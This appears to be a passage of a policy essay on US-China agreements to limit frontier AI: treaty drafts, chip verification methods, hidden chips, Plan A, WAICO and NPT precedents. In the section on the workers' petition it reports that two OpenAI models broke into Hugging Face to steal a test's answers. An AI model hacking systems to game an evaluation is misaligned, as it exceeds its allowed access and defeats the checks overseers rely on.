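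That last power is seriously flawed because the council must approve each such inspection by consensus. Its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious, but a government with something to hide might accept that to keep inspectors from finding proof. Each country should instead have a quota of inspections that the other can't refuse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave the United States and the Soviet Union such quotas for declared sites.

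Under the draft, a country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, countries could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware if they publish their reasons and stop once the danger is over. The other countries would promise not to retaliate.

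Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of 2025 as precedents, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. Against the United States or China, this part of the treaty would be Mutual Assured AI Malfunction with written rules, and it would carry the same risk of nuclear war. The more believable penalty for either country is that the other would start racing again, so the deal must leave neither able to win quickly by breaking it.

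The draft tries to ensure this by requiring a country to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and to surrender or disable its large groups of chips before it leaves. But a superpower that wanted to leave in order to race would hardly surrender or disable those chips voluntarily.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models could not help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people use those models freely. They warned that a later treaty would also have to control the use of any model that could automate much of AI research. By the summer of 2026, however, AI was speeding up research across the industry, so a treaty signed now would need to check what existing models are working on, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether someone is training a new one.

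### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a slowdown instead of a halt. In its scenario, a deal called Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people, then spend up to a decade using those systems, inside guarded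 data centres, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, while the AI Futures Project thinks waiting too long is also dangerous. Arms treaties break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so the equipment inspectors must find keeps getting smaller. Plan A therefore treats the agreement as a limited period in which to solve the safety problem.

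Plan A also deals differently with a breakdown of the agreement. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests that each country hold a switch that can destroy the other's new chips. They could also build new data centres in third countries, so that each could destroy the other's without attacking its territory. The American ones could perhaps be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. These measures would discourage withdrawal more than a promise to surrender chips would. But such a switch is also a weapon, and both governments would worry about a false alarm or a hacker.

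Alexander says that China would see the plan's enforced tie as an improvement, because it is currently losing. The plan would be hard to sell in Washington, because the US is ahead and the president thinks the winner will dominate. The plan avoids this difficulty by assuming that America makes only wise decisions, although it is meant to show China behaving realistically.

A rising ceiling on capabilities would also be harder to enforce than a fixed limit on compute. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, a company could exceed the ceiling by accident, and the two governments could disagree about whether it had. Scher and colleagues propose a cruder rule that is easier to check but would prevent far more progress.

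### Which checks work now

Both proposals start with chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the main reason: frontier AI requires large amounts of compute. Chips are also physical objects, so they are easier to control than data or algorithms.

Harack and colleagues ask which kinds of AI agreement countries could verify, rather than proposing a single treaty. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that companies can train a model across many distant sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and spies use AI for work they want to keep secret. Even so, they expect that after five years of serious effort countries could verify rules on what data centres compute, which isn't possible today. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then. A limit on frontier models is therefore a more realistic goal than detailed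 rules for drones.

Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work if governments adopted it today. Its inspectors would work inside data centres and could order the owner to switch off anything they didn't understand. This view is compatible with Harack and colleagues' judgement because they are looking for checks that countries would accept while their secret work continued.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
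|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Works now | Misses small sites |
| Sales records | Who bought the chips | Works now | Misses smuggled chips |
| Inspectors, seals and cameras | How many chips a site has, and whether they are on | Works now | May expose other secrets |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and forbidden research | Works now, but unreliably | Depends on people willing to talk |
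| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run models but hardly train them | Works with current training methods | New methods may need less traffic |
| Security features in existing chips | That the chips ran the agreed program | Available on some leading chips | May not resist a hostile state |
| Recorders on network cables | What went in and out of the chips | Several months to two years of work | Nobody has used them at this scale |
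| Neutral data centre | Whether secret data followed the rules | A few years of work | Both sides must trust the same building |
| New security features in chips | Where chips are and what they do, from a distance | Two to five years, plus time to make the chips | A rival can't fully examine a finished chip without destroying it |

Recorders on network cables look like the best investment. Putting new features into chips would require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and each government would suspect that the other had hidden something in the chips. Recorders are simpler, and older factories could make them under joint supervision. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which recorders capture the evidence and separate computers with no outside connection examine it, so neither country has to trust the other's chips.

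These devices may be necessary even for a simple limit on compute. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing the total number of operations, or the share used for training, is not enough to tell what a developer is doing. A developer that cheats could report a plausible total and hide a forbidden project within it.

### Hidden chips

The most common objection to such a deal is that China or the United States would hide some of its chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and those sales left few accurate records. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of all existing chips.

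The missing 1.5 per cent could still be dangerous. Suppose China had the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 15,000. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in about 19 hours. In 13 months they could do as much computing as went into Grok 4.

How much this matters depends on what everyone else is doing. Under a complete halt, a small secret project could eventually overtake everyone else. Under Plan A, the open projects keep advancing with almost all the chips, so a secret one would struggle to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is a good argument for a slowdown over a halt, but the estimate is shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

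A secret project also needs electricity, buildings and staff, any of which could reveal it. If four detection methods each had a 30 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year and worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 76 per cent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government that can hide a building from satellites can probably also silence the people who work in it. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, which would help only if they could leave the country.

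### Better algorithms

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100 chips could then reach it in a week without reporting it to inspectors. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, on its own cut the compute required to about a seventh.

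The draft treaty bans research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues dislike the research ban but see no alternative, because a limit on chips alone would slowly stop working. Governments have restricted dangerous research before. A 1946 American law made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory.

AI research will be harder to contain than bomb design. The essential knowledge has been public for years, and a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Automation makes the problem worse, because inspectors who interview a few thousand researchers will miss work that AI agents do. A ban on algorithmic research would now have to cover the agents' work in data centres, so it too depends on checking how people use existing models.

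Neither proposal fully answers this objection. A research ban would probably slow progress, since most scientists obey the law and need salaries and colleagues, but it isn't guaranteed to stop it. That favours an agreement with a deadline and a plan for using the time, as in Plan A, over one that must hold indefinitely.

### Politics and ratification

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. Their treaty would also end America's lead, hurt investors and deprive people of useful AI. Better inspections would reassure a government that wanted to stop but expected the other to cheat, but they wouldn't persuade a government that preferred to race.

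Some Americans would object to the surveillance. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that Plan A mainly covers specialised chips, which cost about $40,000 each, so nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. That is a fair answer for chips, but it doesn't cover a treaty that bans research. American courts might rule that such a ban violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the question.

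The Chinese government could order its companies to comply, but it would have to let American inspectors into places it hides even from its own public. The Soviet Union refused such inspections for decades, then accepted them under a new leader in the 1987 missile treaty, so a Chinese refusal might not be permanent.

An American president also needs support in Congress to make a limit last. The Senate must approve a treaty by two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. It approved the missile-defence treaty of 1972 by 88 to 2, but in 1999 it rejected a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. Congress can instead approve an agreement by simple majorities in both houses, as it did with the limits on missile launchers in 1972.

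A president could also make a purely political deal, but a successor could leave it just as easily. Barack Obama agreed limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 without a treaty, and Donald Trump abandoned them in 2018. Even ratification protects a deal only partly. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Beijing would have good reason to ask for a treaty, and to want an arrangement that would harm whichever side left it.

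Governments could begin with steps that need no ratification. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments first track chips and share information about risks, then warn each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The alert channel that Trump and Xi have agreed to set up fits this sequence, but neither government has announced shared tracking of chips. Each step would give inspectors practice before much depended on them. The disadvantage is that hidden chips accumulate and algorithms improve while the governments build trust.

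### The workers' petition

Developing tools to control the speed of AI progress needs no treaty. In a statement on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", AI workers said that the world lacks these technical and political tools and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the statement (The Standard, 2026, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*).

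The petition did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signatories don't want a pause now but want the option of one later. They were most worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) notes that the statement also describes the pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the signatories disagree about much else.

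It came soon after one of the hacking incidents disclosed that July. Two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, went further, saying survival required a coordinated slowdown.

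The petition is good evidence that people inside the leading American companies would accept a common limit more readily than a unilateral one. It is not evidence about China, and its signatories ask Washington for tools, not an agreement. But a government that wanted a limit in 2028 would have to start building those tools now, and they are cheap by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars, at most about 3 per cent of American private investment in AI in 2025.

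## Whether two countries could set rules for the world

If the United States and China agreed on a limit on frontier AI, they could probably make most other countries accept it, because American and Chinese companies design nearly all the chips that frontier AI needs. No other country or group of countries could impose a limit on those two. Yet by late 2026, the proposals for worldwide rules had come from other countries, from the United Nations, or from China without American support.

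### The positions in late 2026

In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump's position binds nobody, and at home he has relied on voluntary promises. In September he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

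In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which lists aims such as common standards, open-source development and help for poorer countries. The plan is voluntary, even for China. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed two weeks later (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, Fudan University, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported. Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Sputnik. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it needs at most one more.

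WAICO's members will have to pay an annual contribution and give a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, lists the organisation's functions, which include matching supply with demand, training, and coordinating standards. None involves inspecting or limiting AI, and the organisation covers only civilian uses. He thinks WAICO's council might later adopt binding guidelines. If consensus failed, two-thirds of the members present and voting could decide, so with 38 members as few as 18 votes might be enough. For now the benefits are more concrete than the duties. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

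The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, wants something stricter. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

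His call obliges no government to act, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July. Magliveras says that neither can produce binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

The Paris Call of 9 November comes closest to naming duties for AI developers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The companies promise to disclose what their models can do and to have ways of shutting them down, even during training and internal use. They will support independent testing only "where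 appropriate". The governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories commit to sharing information and early warnings about serious incidents, but they have not yet decided whether this needs a new mechanism.

The Paris Call has no deadlines or penalties, and the French group CeSIA says it lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two of the leading American developers signed it despite their government's absence, but no Chinese company did.

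Forums that include both powers have been vaguer. In November a Chinese official said that members of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) had reached an important consensus on AI, but he did not say what it was (Stan (2026), in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*).

### How two nuclear rivals made a rule for others

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best precedent for two countries drafting rules that nearly all others then join. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals, but neither wanted more nuclear powers, and in August 1967 they submitted identical draft treaties to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature the next year and took effect in 1970.

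Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but could not help other countries get them. All other members promised never to acquire any, and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return they received a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. Each also gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb. American allies such as West Germany and Japan kept the protection of American weapons.

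In the 1970s Washington also pressured South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including both superpowers, then agreed on common rules for what they would sell.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. France and China stayed out until 1992. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

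The treaty has already influenced plans for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows some of its principles for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions and visa bans on those that refused to join. Countries with significant power or particular leverage over AI might later join the two on the governing council.

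| | Nuclear weapons | A US-China limit on AI |
|---|---|---|
| What other countries give up | The bomb | Large training runs and unmonitored chips |
| What they receive | Civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament | Chips and AI services for permitted uses, and perhaps a say in the rules |
| What a refuser loses | Reactors, fuel and parts | Chips and chipmaking machines |
| What happens if a few stay out | There are a few more nuclear powers, which others can deter | One of them might build what the deal was meant to prevent |

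Control of chips is the main reason to think the United States and China could set rules for AI worldwide. A country that can't get Nvidia's chips today can try to buy Huawei's. If both governments refused to supply it, it would have almost no other source. Uranium, by contrast, is found in many countries.

The two governments could also use the Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member whether or not it has signed a treaty. In 2004 the council ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the council's 15 votes, and Russia, Britain and France could each veto it.

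A full halt would be easier to defend than the NPT in one respect, because the United States and China would also stop. Under Plan A, the gradual slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, the two countries would keep training stronger models while restraining everyone else. That would repeat the inequality that India rejected in the NPT.

The NPT is a less encouraging model if superintelligence would be decisive or uncontrollable. The world has survived four nuclear powers outside the treaty, but a single country that built an uncontrollable AI system could cause a catastrophe. An AI regime would therefore have to leave fewer countries outside it, and there might be only a few years to persuade them to join.

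### How long a two-country deal would last

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China made a deal without global enforcement, the developer next closest to the frontier would overtake both countries "likely in a couple of years". That is about four times the delay they think the United States could gain by pausing alone. They add that nobody knows how much further that developer would have to go to build superintelligence, so a deal that failed this way would not bring immediate disaster.

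The estimate is rough, but the shortage of chips elsewhere makes it plausible. The United States and China had about 90 per cent of the computing power that Pilz and colleagues surveyed in 2025. But the next developer might start from a stronger position than it has now. If the two governments halted work at home, researchers from OpenAI or DeepSeek could move to a country that welcomed them, and they would take much of their knowledge with them.

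Falling costs also limit how long a deal could last without other countries. Many governments and companies could afford 10,000 H100 chips, which were worth about $310 million in 2025. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, those chips would need about 19 months to do as much computing as xAI used to train Grok 4. But if the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, as in the estimate they cite, the same chips could train an equally able model in about two months after two years of better algorithms, and in three weeks after three years.

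Progress would probably slow during a halt, though, because the two countries do most of the research that reduces the compute needed for training. If that compute fell by only half each year, after three years those chips would need more than two months to train a model that matches Grok 4, instead of three weeks.

### Models that anyone can already download

No agreement can recall open-weight models. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are already on computers in many countries, and anyone with enough chips can run them, remove their safeguards or train them further. Such models become less important during a race as newer models surpass them, but a halt would stop that, because a model that was six months behind when the two countries stopped would stay six months behind the best that either could legally build.

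This seriously limits any deal meant to stop hackers or terrorists from misusing current models. It matters less for a deal to prevent superintelligence. The downloaded models can help with AI research, but their owners would still need many chips to train a much stronger successor, and the deal could restrict those chips.

A limit on future releases of open-weight models would take away one of Beijing's ways of winning influence abroad. The economist Alicia García Herrero argues in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that Beijing wants these models to become the global default, especially in poorer countries, where price matters more than small gains in performance. She also points out that companies earn little from models they give away, so they might find a restriction easier to accept if it let them charge for their best models.

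### Chipmakers and resentment

The two powers also depend on countries with their own interests. Besides processors from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, they need high-bandwidth memory, mostly from South Korea, and other essential machines and chemicals from Japan. A limit on AI would cut demand for all of these. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking machines after American pressure, so Washington can get their help, but a limit on AI would be a much larger sacrifice for them.

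Taiwan is the hardest case. Beijing claims the island and would not let it sign an agreement as a state, while many Taiwanese would see a US-China agreement about their factories as a bargain over their future. The legal problem could be avoided in the same way as for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the UN, but it admits the UN's nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A similar arrangement would not settle what Taiwan should receive for letting inspectors into the factories that give other countries a reason to defend it.

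Many other governments would resent two powers telling them what to do. At WAICO's launch, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" or companies (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. China encourages this resentment. It has told the UN that a small number of developed countries must not dictate global AI rules, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Beijing would find it awkward to write such rules with Washington and then enforce them on the countries it had promised to champion.

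The NPT suggests that resentment alone may not defeat a regime. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, largely because the nuclear powers had not kept their promise to disarm. The nuclear powers boycotted the talks, yet almost all the countries that voted for the ban have stayed in the NPT, because they are safer if their neighbours do too. An AI deal could rely on the same motive only if other governments believed that an uncontrolled system would endanger them. A government that saw AI mainly as a route out of poverty would care more about cheap access to chips and models. The Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which inspectors could monitor far more easily than chips scattered among private owners.

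### Two rival blocs

If the United States and China don't agree, each may write rules for its own followers. China already has WAICO, and Amodei wants America to lead a coalition of democracies. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 writes for CEIAS that WAICO can be useful to Beijing without replacing existing bodies, because it can make Chinese ideas about state control of the internet seem normal, and its members can then promote those ideas elsewhere.

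His fellow contributor Veronika Blablová is less sure that WAICO will set rules. She sees it mostly as a new framework for projects that China already runs with individual countries, and expects Chinese standards to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. She thinks American policy helps China here. The United States briefly required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, which made China look like the more predictable partner. Washington gave Brazil and Indonesia, which had joined WAICO in July, another reason to think so in November, when it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to them.

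Two blocs could each improve safety among their own members. Blablová suggests that WAICO could encourage more rigorous testing of Chinese models, which would help every country that uses them. But neither bloc could inspect the other, and each would worry that strict rules would let its rival get ahead. The race would continue, so this arrangement fails as a global regime. The blocs could become useful if their leaders later made a deal, because each leader could bring its followers into it, much as the superpowers restrained their allies under the NPT.

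### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some influence over AI but no frontier industry to rival America's or China's. They can't stop either country from training a model in its own data centres, but they do have leverage over future chips. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea jointly refused to supply anyone who ignored an agreed limit, both powers would eventually find it harder to get new chips, though those already installed would keep working. The three countries are unlikely to try this, because their companies would lose business and because Japan and South Korea rely on American troops for their defence.

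The middle powers are also divided. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI on 21 September, but that France, which organised the Paris Call seven weeks later, did not sign.

The 1997 treaty banning landmines is a fair guide to what such a coalition could achieve. Canada led the effort, and more than 150 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty still helped make landmines less acceptable and nearly ended the legal trade in them. But a middle-power treaty on AI would protect its members much less, because a country that gives up landmines is safer from its own mines whatever its rivals do, while a country without frontier AI is still exposed to other countries' systems.

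More realistically, they can prepare rules that Washington and Beijing could adopt later. The Paris signatories want common methods for testing models and a public store of results, and Britain already has an experienced testing institute. Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Both the United States and China are members. Smaller countries could also supply inspectors and neutral sites, which each power might trust more than anything its rival offered.

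### A convention when AI takes off

In "A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion", William MacAskill proposes waiting until the danger is clearer and then moving very fast. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, so much that decades of change happen in a few years or less. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates the proposal to January 2026.

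A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, using agreed benchmarks and economic indicators. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or take other aggressive steps. The delegates would draft treaties on AI development and on problems rapid progress might bring, such as new weapons, the ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

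MacAskill compares this to the founding of the UN, which many countries joined even though the United States largely wrote its charter. He concedes that the United States would probably have the final say at his convention too. It would give up little, since a month is only a sixth of its present lead in public models. He argues that a clear trigger would make it easier for politicians to act, and that better AI could help the delegates think through the issues.

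The trigger may be the weakest part of the plan. AI was already speeding up research across the industry in the summer of 2026, and no convention was called. A panel might act too late if it waited for proof, but if it acted early it would face a president who thinks warnings about AI come from "negative forces". One month is also very short. The conference that finished the UN charter in 1945 took two months, even though it started from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill expects governments to do much of the work in advance, so they would have to start before the trigger he is counting on to persuade them.

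He also considers the objection that the United States could ignore the treaties once superintelligence had made it dominant. He answers that the treaties could include their own means of enforcement, such as requiring countries to develop further AI together. That would work only if China and others could still make the United States comply, so the panel would have to act before the American lead became decisive. It would also need a quick way to check the pause, since a month is too short for slow checks to reveal that a rival never stopped.
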